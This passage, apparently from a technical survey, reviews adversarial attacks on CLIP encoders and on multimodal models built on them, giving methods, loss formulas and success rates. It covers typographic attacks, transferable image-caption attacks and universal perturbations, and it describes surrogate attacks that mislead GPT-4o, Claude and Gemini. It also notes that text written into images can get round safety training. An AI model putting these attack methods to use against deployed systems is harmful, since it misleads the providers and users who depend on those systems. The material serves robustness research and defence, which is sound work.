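Goh and colleagues discovered the attack while studying individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Each neuron measures how strongly some feature is present in the image. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to "$$$". The researchers called these multimodal neurons.

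Such neurons make CLIP easy to mislead. Goh and colleagues approximate a label's score as a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, whose weights depend on the label's text. Suppose the finance neuron has a weight of 2 for the label "piggy bank", and writing "$$$" on a photograph raises that neuron's activity from 0 to 3. The score for "piggy bank" then rises by 6 (before CLIP rescales the vectors to equal length), even if the photograph shows a dog. OpenAI reported that CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank this way.

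To measure success rates, the researchers printed a word eight times at fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the photographs with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. An attack counted as successful if the classifier ranked the intended class first.

| Word added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
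| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* succeeded 97% of the time, but an average word would probably do worse, because the researchers had looked for neurons that were sensitive to text and searched the ImageNet class names for short names that worked well. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, a 2021 follow-up, a small "bike" label on a picture of a Ford Model T made CLIP less certain but did not change its answer. Larger labels did change it, but misspelled labels did not have the same effect.

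Shared neurons may not be the whole explanation. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) found that added words disrupted CLIP's image classification regardless of how their meaning related to the picture, and that the image encoder represented a superimposed word differently from the corresponding image. The attack can work without a shared representation, as long as the written word moves the image vector towards the text vector of the wrong label.

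### Captions or architecture

Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a scaled-up ResNet-50. The multimodal neurons they examined are in its last convolutional layer, before the final attention pooling. So a vision transformer's self-attention can't explain this model's vulnerability.

Written words probably mislead CLIP because it is trained on captions, which often repeat words that appear in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined images from LAION-2B, a public collection of image-caption pairs, and found text in 54.60% of them. About 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the words exactly. A model that has to pick the right caption out of thousands can therefore often do so by reading the text in the image.

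The ideal control would be a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet labels and attacked with the same words, but no such test seems to have been published. In a smaller comparison, Goh and colleagues found that a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older CNN trained on labels, did not respond significantly to text.

Label-trained CNNs sometimes react to writing, but apparently as a visual pattern. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a VGG-16 that uses the watermarks as evidence for "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) analysed 20 ImageNet models and found that they reacted much more to Chinese watermarks than to Latin, Hindi or numeric ones. An attacker could use such a watermark to get the answer "carton", but writing "iPod" on an apple would presumably do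 little.

Training on captions is therefore the likely cause, but without the ResNet control this isn't quite proved.

### Photographs with sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on real photographs. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 images. The researchers made a clean version of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's own colour, and a third version with the word printed digitally. Each encoder had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A score well below that means the encoder usually chose the written word.

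Across 99 encoders, handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average and digital text by 36. The table shows some individual results.

| Encoder | Training data | No word | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.19% | 32.90% | 26.36% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.59% | 39.71% | 20.24% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (CNN) | LAION-2B | 98.79% | 66.84% | 52.28% |
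| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption | 98.36% | 91.82% | 85.10% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 13 billion examples | 98.88% | 79.33% | 64.17% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 128 million examples | 89.75% | 90.61% | 90.61% |

Architecture makes little consistent difference. Westerhoff and colleagues report that OpenAI's ViTs averaged 43.63% on the handwritten words and its ResNets 35.76%, and conclude that ViTs are more robust. But most of that gap comes from ViT-B/32, which scored 60.81%; the other three ViTs averaged 37.9%. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the base-size ConvNeXt did slightly worse than ViT-B/16, while a large ConvNeXt did better than ViT-L/14 (67.18% against 62.53%).

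Training data matters far more. The ViT-B/16 rows in the table differ by 52 points under handwriting. Some of this gap reflects the amount of training, since the CommonPool model saw about 1 billion examples and the LAION-2B model 34 billion. The choice of examples also has a large effect. With 1 billion examples, ViT-B/16 scored 88.72% when trained on unfiltered CommonPool data but only 71.15% when OpenAI's CLIP had selected the best-matching image-caption pairs. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that such filtering passes the weakness on to the new model. A model that reads text in images will tend to favour images with the caption written in them.

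The last row also suggests that a model learns to read gradually. With 128 million examples, the encoder recognised objects fairly well, and the added words did not reduce its accuracy. It recognised objects better with 13 billion examples but became vulnerable to the added words.

### Multimodal models built on these encoders

Many models that answer questions about images use a CLIP encoder and pass its output to a language model. All the LLaVA models in the SCAM tests use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336×336. By itself, this encoder scored only 33.85% on images containing misleading handwritten words. Westerhoff and colleagues gave each multimodal model the same two choices in a written prompt.

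| Model | No word | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The 34-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller ones, though all use the same encoder. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, and a stronger language model can apparently separate it from the written word. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

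Replacing the encoder didn't help either. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small LLaVA with an encoder that had scored 74.76% by itself on images with added words, but the combined model scored 45.48%, compared with 54.69% for the original. Accuracy on images without added words also fell, from 97.16% to 89.66%, so the new combination may have needed different training settings.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Attackers can also now do more than cause wrong labels. According to *QuISE* (2026), they can write harmful instructions into an image to get around safety training that covers only typed text.

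### Differences from small-noise attacks

A typographic attack can change 7–8% of the pixels by any amount but leaves the rest untouched, so it is closer to a patch attack than to noise within a small max-norm budget. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) describes the visible word as more conspicuous than imperceptible noise. But labels and signs are common, and people may not recognise one as an attack. *QuISE* describes newer methods that choose the words and their position to fit the scene.

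The attacker needs no weights, gradients or queries, only a guess at a word that the system might use as a label. The attack also survives being photographed, which often destroys finely tuned noise. All the handwritten SCAM images are ordinary smartphone photographs.

Written-word attacks also transfer between models for a different reason than adversarial noise does. Noise computed on a surrogate model transfers only to the extent that the target model shares the surrogate's weaknesses, and making another model give one chosen wrong answer is especially hard. A written-word attack needs no surrogate, and the attacker chooses the wrong answer by writing it down. The attack relies on an ability to read that the target models learned from similar captions. It can therefore work on both a CLIP ResNet and a CLIP ViT, yet fail on a ViT that has not learned to read.

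### Switching off the heads that carry text

One remedy is to filter out or blur text in CLIP's training images, as *Less is More* (2023) did, but this requires training a new model.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, instead edit a trained ViT without gradient steps. They first trained simple classifiers on the class token at every layer to see where the object or the added word could be identified. Information about the object built up gradually, while the word became readable rather suddenly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added the information about the word, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

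Each attention head's score was the share of the class token's attention to image patches that went to patches with text. The scores came from 10,000 photographs with words added in the bottom two rows of patches. In a model with 14 rows, a head that attended evenly would score 2/14, or about 0.14. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

Dyslexify tries switching off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. It keeps a head off if this improves accuracy on images with added words, and stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by a full point or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In ViT-B, this switched off 8 of 144 heads.

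The next table gives results for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with and without words added to the images. Word reading measures how often a model, given a short list of words, picks the one shown in a picture.

| Encoder | Clean images | Added words | Added words, blurred instead | Word reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.36% → 75.00% | 46.94% → 66.84% | 68.52% | 55.53% → 25.03% |
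| ViT-L | 79.76% → 79.52% | 51.90% → 72.22% | 75.12% | 65.77% → 35.50% |
| ViT-H | 83.74% → 83.40% | 54.08% → 75.34% | 79.98% | 63.50% → 51.27% |
| ViT-G | 83.24% → 82.58% | 46.70% → 68.76% | 79.56% | 65.10% → 51.40% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.06% → 84.72% | 61.90% → 78.64% | 80.84% | 74.84% → 54.47% |

The gain is 17–22 points, and clean accuracy hardly changes. But the edited models are worse at reading, scoring 12–31 points lower in this test, so they are a poor choice for any task that involves text. In a model for diagnosing skin cancer, misleading labels had cut accuracy on one dataset from 84.10% to 62.10%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.40%.

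The fourth column shows a simpler defence that did better on every encoder. A text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them before CLIP processes the image. Both steps have to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify edits the model once and adds no computation afterwards.

Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, arguing that this isn't feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, without needing gradients. The defence also protects only the class token, so in models such as LLaVA, which also use the patch tokens, the text can still reach the language model through those.

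Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) improve the search for heads in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They object that Dyslexify measures where a head attends without checking what information it passes on, so they break each head's output into simpler features and look for heads whose features respond to text. Over five ViTs, average accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, was 55.1% without a defence, 66.1% with Dyslexify and 70.8% with their method. Hufe and colleagues' own figures for Dyslexify, obtained with more data, average 68.5%, so about half of the 4.7-point lead may come from the amount of data. A variant of the new method that switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 0.4, but scored 69.4% on RTA-100.

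*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports more encouraging results for multimodal models. Intervening on the parts of their vision encoders that carry information about text, again without retraining, substantially improved several models' answers to questions about images with misleading text.

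## Attacks that carry from one CLIP-style model to others

OpenAI's CLIP is one of many models that match images with text, and an attacker may not know which one a system uses. Two kinds of attack address this problem. One changes an image and its caption together so that models no longer match them. The other uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads many encoders when added to almost any image.

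### Changing the image and the caption together

Researchers usually test the first kind of attack on retrieval. In text retrieval, a model gets a photograph and has to find its caption among thousands, while in image retrieval it gets a caption and has to find the photograph. The attack succeeds if the correct match ranked first before the attack but not after it.

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, tested four models that became the standard set for later studies. Two are versions of CLIP, one with a ViT-B/16 image encoder (CLIP-ViT) and one with a ResNet-101 (CLIP-CNN). The other two, ALBEF and TCL, also have a ViT-B/16 image encoder but add a third network that merges image and text. These two models make a shortlist by vector similarity, then rank it with the third network. The attacker could change each pixel value by up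 to 2/255 and replace one word of the caption.

In white-box tests on ALBEF, changing a word made text retrieval fail in 7.3% of cases, changing the image in 59.2% and changing both in 66.4%. But if the two changes are computed separately, they can move the text and image vectors in the same direction, so the vectors stay close together and the model still matches the text to the image.

Co-Attack, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, coordinates the two changes. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) describes how it works on CLIP. The attacker first alters the caption with BERT-Attack, which finds the most influential word and tries replacements suggested by a language model. The attacker then perturbs the image to raise two terms, shown here without weights:

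D(f_I(x′), f_T(t′)) + D(f_I(x′), f_I(x))

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term pushes the image x′ away from the altered caption t′, and the second pushes it away from the clean image x. For ALBEF and TCL, the attacker instead pushes the output of the merging network away from its original value.

### Why a single caption is not enough

Co-Attack was designed for models whose weights the attacker has. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that it transfers poorly to other models and attributed this to its use of a single image-caption pair. For example, a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee may have the captions "A dog jumps for a frisbee" and "A brown animal plays in a park". The attacker moves the image away from the first caption on the surrogate model, but on another model it may end up near the second,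 which is also a correct match. Lu and colleagues found this in around half of the failed transfers they examined.

Their set-level guidance attack (SGA) uses all the captions of an image and several resized copies of it, with a little noise added. It has three stages:

1. Replace a word in each caption so that the caption is less similar to the clean image.
2. Perturb the image to minimise its similarity to all the altered captions at all sizes, Σᵢ Σₛ cos(f_I(g(x′, s)), f_T(tᵢ′)), where g resizes the image to scale s.
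3. Return to the original captions and choose the replacement words again, this time to minimise similarity to the perturbed image.

Using more captions only partly solves the problem. Of the images that fooled ALBEF under Co-Attack, 40.8% failed to fool CLIP-ViT because of another correct caption. Under SGA, the share was 34.7%. For CLIP-CNN, it fell from 42.9% under Co-Attack to 38.6% under SGA.

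### How much one changed word does

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran these attacks under the same conditions. The table gives success rates for text retrieval on 1,000 images from Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each. The limits were the same as before (2/255 for the image and one word for the caption). PGD changes only the image, and BERT-Attack changes only the caption.

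| Attack | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN | CLIP-CNN to CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.69% | 8.34% | 1.98% | 5.75% | 0.74% |
| BERT-Attack | 12.75% | 29.20% | 9.18% | 30.40% | 27.12% |
| Co-Attack | 18.65% | 29.57% | 10.32% | 32.95% | 27.61% |
| SGA | 45.84% | 32.39% | 12.41% | 38.44% | 31.53% |
| SimVLA | 63.65% | 52.52% | 22.00% | 55.56% | 50.60% |

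In the older attacks, most of the success comes from the changed word. Co-Attack transfers from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT barely more often than the text-only BERT-Attack, so its image perturbation adds almost nothing. SGA's image perturbation adds much more from ALBEF to TCL, which has the same structure, but only a few points between ALBEF and CLIP-ViT.

Word changes also transfer with almost no loss of success. BERT-Attack fools CLIP-ViT 28.34% of the time when computed on CLIP-ViT, and 27–30% when computed on any of the other three models. This is not very surprising, because replacing an important word can change what the caption means. If "dog" becomes "cat", a model is arguably right to stop matching the caption to a photograph of a dog. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies limited the number of replaced words but not their meaning.

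A test of defences supports this reading. When a defender who knew which words SGA had altered replaced them with random strings, SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT fell only from 32.4% to 30.3%. Deleting the words instead lowered it only to 27.9%. Much of the damage seems to come from losing the original word, whatever replaces it.

### Which parts of the pipeline matter

Several later attacks kept SGA's three stages and added more elaborate losses. Ren and colleagues went the other way. Their simpler attack, SimVLA, changes each stage:

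- In the first stage, it chooses the word to replace by comparing the caption with the image. BERT-Attack masks each word in turn and looks for the largest change in the text vector, which may come from a word that has little to do with the picture. SimVLA looks for the word whose removal takes the caption furthest from the image.
- In the second, it drops the word least related to the image from the altered caption before using that caption to guide the perturbation.
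- It leaves out the third stage.

SimVLA also replaces PGD with an existing optimiser that searches for flat regions of the loss. The next table shows text-retrieval results with ALBEF as the surrogate when each change is undone separately.

| Version | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SimVLA | 52.52% | 56.69% | 63.65% |
| Word chosen from the caption alone | 41.60% | 50.18% | 60.85% |
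| No word dropped in the second stage | 51.49% | 57.18% | 63.54% |
| Third stage kept | 45.77% | 51.78% | 62.65% |
| Ordinary PGD | 50.67% | 55.09% | 59.43% |

On the two CLIP models, choosing a better word has the largest effect, followed by dropping the third stage. On TCL, the optimiser has the largest effect, which is consistent with the earlier indication that image perturbations transfer best between ALBEF and TCL. Dropping a word in the second stage makes almost no difference.

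Ren and colleagues think the third stage overfits the caption to the surrogate. When they removed it from SGA, the image and caption ended up slightly closer together on ALBEF, but success on CLIP-ViT rose from 32.4% to 35.7%. They conclude that removing it helps the other three-stage attacks too, but in their own results SA-AET, the strongest of these, did slightly worse without it. Its average success across all twelve reported rates fell from 37.2% to 36.9%. Removing the stage does save some time.

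Letting SimVLA change two words instead of one raised its success rate on CLIP-ViT from 52.5% to 69.3%, nearly as much as raising the pixel budget eightfold to 16/255, which brought it to 72.2%. Allowing five word changes raised it to 93.9%, but a caption changed that much may describe a different scene.

SimVLA succeeded on 52.5% of images against undefended CLIP-ViT, 64.6% against a CLIP model fine-tuned with TeCoA and 52.2% against one fine-tuned with FARE, so neither defence helped noticeably. Both defences train only the image encoder and don't protect against a changed word. The comparison may be unfair to them, because the attack's success rates against the defended models are all exact multiples of 0.1%. This suggests that those rates cover all 1,000 images, including those the models got wrong without any attack.

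### Correcting or redirecting the gradient

Two other attacks from 2026 are also meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure and remove this overfitting. They computed perturbations on nearly featureless pictures, such as the average of all images in the dataset, and added them to real photographs. Perturbations computed with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate still fooled CLIP-ViT, although they did not depend on the photographs' content. They transferred fairly well to CLIP-CNN but much less well to ALBEF and TCL.

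Their method, DeBias-Attack, uses such a perturbation to obtain a reference gradient r and subtracts most of the part of the main gradient g that points the same way:

d = g − β · max(⟨g, r⟩, 0)/‖r‖² · r

Suppose β = 0.9, g = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0). The part of g along r is (3, 0), and subtracting 0.9 times that part from g gives d = (0.3, 4). The attacker adds d to the gradient at the current image and takes the sign of the sum as the next step.

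At a budget of 8/255, with ALBEF as the surrogate, this correction raised success on CLIP-ViT from 56.9% to 70.1% but lowered it on TCL from 93.3% to 91.9%. This would be expected if the subtracted part helps only against models like the surrogate. However, the result is sensitive to β. At β = 1, success on CLIP-ViT was only 63.9%, and a gradual trade-off is hard to reconcile with such a sharp drop. Some of the gain may come from choosing β on the same test used to measure success.

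*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) widens the search instead. Its attack, RAO, stores the gradients from all earlier steps and mixes them with random weights into ten candidate directions. It keeps the candidates that give a higher loss than the clean image, computes new gradients at the points they lead to and at the current image, and adds up the resulting steps. The loss pushes the image away from its own captions and towards unrelated ones. For the caption, RAO tries replacements at every position and compares each with the whole image and five crops of it. SADCA, from *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also uses unrelated captions, and alternates between updating the image and the text.

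RAO beat every earlier attack in the comparison on all 24 transfer measurements, but its new search, which mixes gradients, contributed little to this. Better word choice and ordinary image augmentation contributed more. From CLIP-ViT to TCL, the complete attack succeeded on 33.8% of images. The image attack alone reached 13.9%, which fell to 11.6% without the mixed gradients and to 5.3% without random cropping, shifting and resizing as well. Altering the caption alone reached 20.1%, about twice the rate of BERT-Attack.

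### ViT and CNN encoders after similar training

These four models allow a comparison between the effects of architecture and training. CLIP-ViT learned from the same image-text pairs as CLIP-CNN, and it has the same kind of image encoder as ALBEF but was trained differently. The table gives RAO's success rates for text retrieval at 2/255.

| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
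| ALBEF | – | 74.71% | 62.33% | 67.18% |
| TCL | 69.13% | – | 61.84% | 66.41% |
| CLIP-ViT | 32.01% | 33.83% | – | 83.52% |
| CLIP-CNN | 25.23% | 26.34% | 68.96% | – |

Comparisons are fairest within a column, because the target models differ in how easily a changed word misleads them. BERT-Attack fools the two CLIP models about 30% of the time and the other two models only 9–15% of the time. This difference probably explains part of why the attack succeeds almost twice as often in one direction between ALBEF and CLIP-ViT as in the other.

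Within each column, the best surrogate is the model closest to the victim in training and overall design, even if its image encoder is of another kind. Sharing a ViT encoder with the victim isn't enough to make an attack transfer. CLIP-CNN is a better surrogate for CLIP-ViT than ALBEF is, even though ALBEF also has a ViT encoder. The gap is only 7 points, and it disappears with SimVLA, which fooled CLIP-ViT about equally often whether the surrogate was CLIP-CNN (50.6%) or ALBEF (52.5%).

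Architecture still has some effect. CLIP-ViT is a better surrogate than CLIP-CNN for attacking both ALBEF and TCL, by about 7 points. Attacks also transfer more often from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN than in reverse, partly because CLIP-CNN is easier to fool. Attacks from ALBEF and TCL also succeed against it more often than against CLIP-ViT.

### One pattern for many encoders

The retrieval attacks need a new perturbation for every image and rely heavily on control over the caption, whereas a universal perturbation needs neither. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a universal perturbation that would work on new images, encoders and tasks at the same time.

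X-Transfer's loss is a version of the label-free attack on CLIP. It uses cosine similarity instead of distance and averages over many images and several encoders:

minimise over δ: average of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) over images x and the chosen encoders fᵢ

The budget is 12/255. The loss works for encoders with vectors of different lengths, because it compares each encoder only with itself.

What sets the method apart is its large pool of surrogates. Attacking 64 encoders at every step would take a lot of computation, so X-Transfer picks a few each time, treating the choice like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives each encoder the score

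Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

and uses the encoders with the highest scores. Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, so it is high if the pattern does not yet fool that encoder. The second term favours encoders that have had few turns, where nᵢ is the number of times encoder i has been chosen and n is the total for all encoders. Suppose n is 1,000. An encoder with R = 0.5 and 100 turns scores 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87, while one with R = 0.2 and only 25 turns scores 0.2 + 0.74 = 0.94. X-Transfer picks the second, although the pattern already fools it more thoroughly.

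Huang and colleagues used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and picked 4, 8 and 16 of them, respectively, at each step. They computed the patterns on ImageNet photographs and tested them on nine CLIP-style encoders that were not in any pool. Their success rate is the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a 75% success rate.

| Pattern | Zero-shot, average of eight datasets | ImageNet | Text retrieval |
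|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC, the best earlier method | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Same loss as X-Transfer, one surrogate | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

The average combines very different rates for individual datasets. With the largest pool, the rate was 97.8% on CIFAR-100 but 57.1% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10 it was 87.6%, which must be close to the maximum for an untargeted attack, because random guessing among ten labels gives 10% accuracy.

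The same patterns also affected larger models that answer questions and write captions. CIDEr, the score used for captions, measures how well they agree with captions written by people.

| Model | Image encoder | COCO captions, one surrogate | COCO captions, pool of 64 | Questions (OK-VQA), pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 34.1% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 9.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
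| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12.3% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 18.9% | 64.1% | 53.7% |

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same image encoder, but the adversarial pattern removes more than twice as much of BLIP-2's caption score as of MiniGPT-4's, so the encoder alone does not determine how well the attack works. The models use different language models and input image sizes, and Huang and colleagues had to stretch the pattern to fit the larger sizes.

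A targeted version of the pattern moves every image towards a sentence the attacker chooses. When that sentence was among the possible labels, the nine encoders picked it for 57.2% of ImageNet images and for an average of 80.4% of images across the eight datasets. The pattern had less effect on the larger models' wording. LLaVA's captions for COCO images scored 14.2 out of 100 for overlap with the target sentence, although other parts of the captions became less accurate.

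The untargeted patterns look to people like buildings mixed with bits of text, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. How the patterns look depends on the surrogates' training data. For example, encoders trained on satellite images produce patterns that look like satellite images.

### Number, variety or kind of surrogate

Most of the gain came from moving from one surrogate to 16, which added 20.8 points to the zero-shot average. Doubling the pool to 32 added 4.4 points, and doubling it again to 64 added 2.0. Using one of the 16 surrogates at each step worked about as well as using all of them, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0.

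The selection rule contributed little. Random picks from the pool of 16 averaged 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full rule. Huang and colleagues call the preference for hard-to-fool encoders the main driver of the method's success, but by these figures it accounts for about 2 of the 21 points.

Adding surrogates helped only with a suitable loss. ETU, an earlier universal attack with a loss designed for CLIP, reached 49.8% with one surrogate and 48.2% with X-Transfer's pool of 16. The images used to compute the pattern mattered much less. Switching from ImageNet to COCO photographs lowered the average from 69.2% to 65.4%.

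The kind of surrogate clearly matters when an attack uses only one. C-PGC averaged 51.6% with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and 24.3% with OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-101, although both were trained on the same data. Seven of the nine victims are ViTs, which favours a ViT surrogate, but the results for each architecture show the same asymmetry as the retrieval attacks. Patterns from ViTs carry over to ResNets, while patterns from ResNets do poorly on ViTs.

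This makes the effect of pool size harder to interpret. ResNets make up 4 of the 16 encoders in the smallest pool, 3 of the 32 in the next and 3 of the 64 in the largest, and only the largest includes the biggest ViTs. The gains from larger pools could therefore come from better surrogates as much as from more of them. The larger pools also contain near-duplicates, such as checkpoints of the same model saved one training epoch apart, so they are less varied than their size suggests.

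Results for visible patches have a similar problem. The average success rate of a universal patch rose from 49.9% with 16 encoders to 96.0% with 64, but Huang and colleagues also cut the penalty on patch size by two-thirds, and larger patches do more damage.

None of the experiments varies the mix of encoders while keeping their number fixed. Comparing 16 ViTs trained on the same data, 16 ViTs trained on different data, and a mixed pool of 16 encoders would show whether variety helps and, if so, whether the encoders need to differ in architecture or in training.

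## Using CLIP to attack commercial multimodal models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to multimodal models without publishing the weights, so an attacker needs a surrogate. Since 2023, researchers have used open CLIP encoders as the surrogate because many multimodal models have a vision encoder trained in a similar way.

The usual attack is targeted. The attacker picks a source photograph x, for example of a butterfly, and a target photograph x_t, for example of a person in bed with cats, and looks for the perturbation that makes their vectors as similar as possible:

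maximise over δ: average over encoders fᵢ of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the attack works, people still see a butterfly, but a closed model asked to describe the image writes about a person and cats. These attacks compute a new perturbation for each pair of source and target images, whereas X-Transfer adds the same pattern to every image. The target is a photograph because AttackVLM, an early attack of this kind, transferred better when it matched another image than when it matched a sentence.

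### M-Attack

Until 2025, these attacks mostly failed on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the failures and found that the perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and contained few recognisable details of the target scene. The perturbations still sometimes affected the models' descriptions. In 45–76% of the failed cases, Gemini 2.0 described the image in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract".

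M-Attack adds random cropping. At each of 300 steps, the attacker cuts out a random part of the perturbed image (at least half of it), enlarges it to full size and moves its vector towards the target's. Every crop has to resemble the target scene, so the perturbation ends up with details of that scene in many places, especially near the centre, which most crops include. M-Attack averages the similarity over three CLIP vision transformers with patches 32, 16 and 14 pixels wide.

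In a test on 100 image pairs with perturbations limited to 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier attack had reached 42%, 48% and 23%. With perturbations limited to 8/255, M-Attack's success rates were 82%, 46% and 5%.

Without cropping, the attack brought the image vector closest to the target on the surrogates but succeeded least often on the commercial models. This is the same overfitting that Dong and colleagues described for CNNs. The effect of leaving out a surrogate also depended on which commercial model was attacked. Leaving out ViT-B/32 cut the success rate on Claude from 26% to 3% but barely affected GPT-4o. Leaving out the largest encoder cut the rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%.

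### FOA-Attack

A single vector for the whole image leaves out much of the detail in it. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, therefore match the patch tokens as well. Their FOA-Attack sorts each image's tokens into three or five clusters, represents each cluster by its centre, and pairs the clusters of the two images by solving an optimal transport problem:

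minimise over π: Σ πₐᵦ · (1 − cos(uₐ, vᵦ))

Here uₐ is a cluster centre of the perturbed image, vᵦ is one of the target, and πₐᵦ is the share of cluster a assigned to cluster b. Every cluster in both images has to be fully assigned. Suppose u₁ has cosines of 0.8 with v₁ and 0.3 with v₂, while u₂ has cosines of 0.7 and 0.4. Both are closest to v₁, but one has to be paired with v₂. Pairing u₁ with v₁ and u₂ with v₂ gives the higher total similarity (0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, compared with 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0). If v₁ stands for the cats and v₂ for the bed, the attacker can't match both clusters to the cats and leave out the bed. The attacker changes the pixels to increase the total similarity of this pairing and reduce the distance between the whole-image vectors.

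When an attack with three clusters fails, FOA-Attack tries again with more. If the attacker learns of the failure from the victim model's answer, the method is no longer a pure transfer attack.

FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the attack. It gives less weight to encoders on which the loss is falling quickly, so that the easy ones don't dominate. A follow-up, IAU-FOA, instead gives more weight to encoders on which the similarity is rising quickly. The researchers report that both attacks outperform earlier ones, so the direction of this adjustment probably matters little. With the follow-up's settings, an encoder whose similarity has just risen by 5% gets only about 5% more weight than one whose similarity has not changed.

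The follow-up, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), also relaxes the rule that every cluster needs a partner. A patch of background may have no real counterpart in the target, and forcing a match could steer the attack towards a chance similarity in one surrogate.

### O-Attack and representational similarity

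M-Attack and FOA-Attack use only the surrogates' final layer. In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, asked whether earlier layers could help too. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the vectors that two layers produce for the same images, one image per row, with each layer's average vector subtracted. Each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is the cosine between two tables, one for each layer, that list how similar the layer's vectors are for every pair of images. It is high if both layers produce similar vectors for two photographs of cats and a very different one for a truck, even if the layers' vectors have different lengths or point in unrelated directions.

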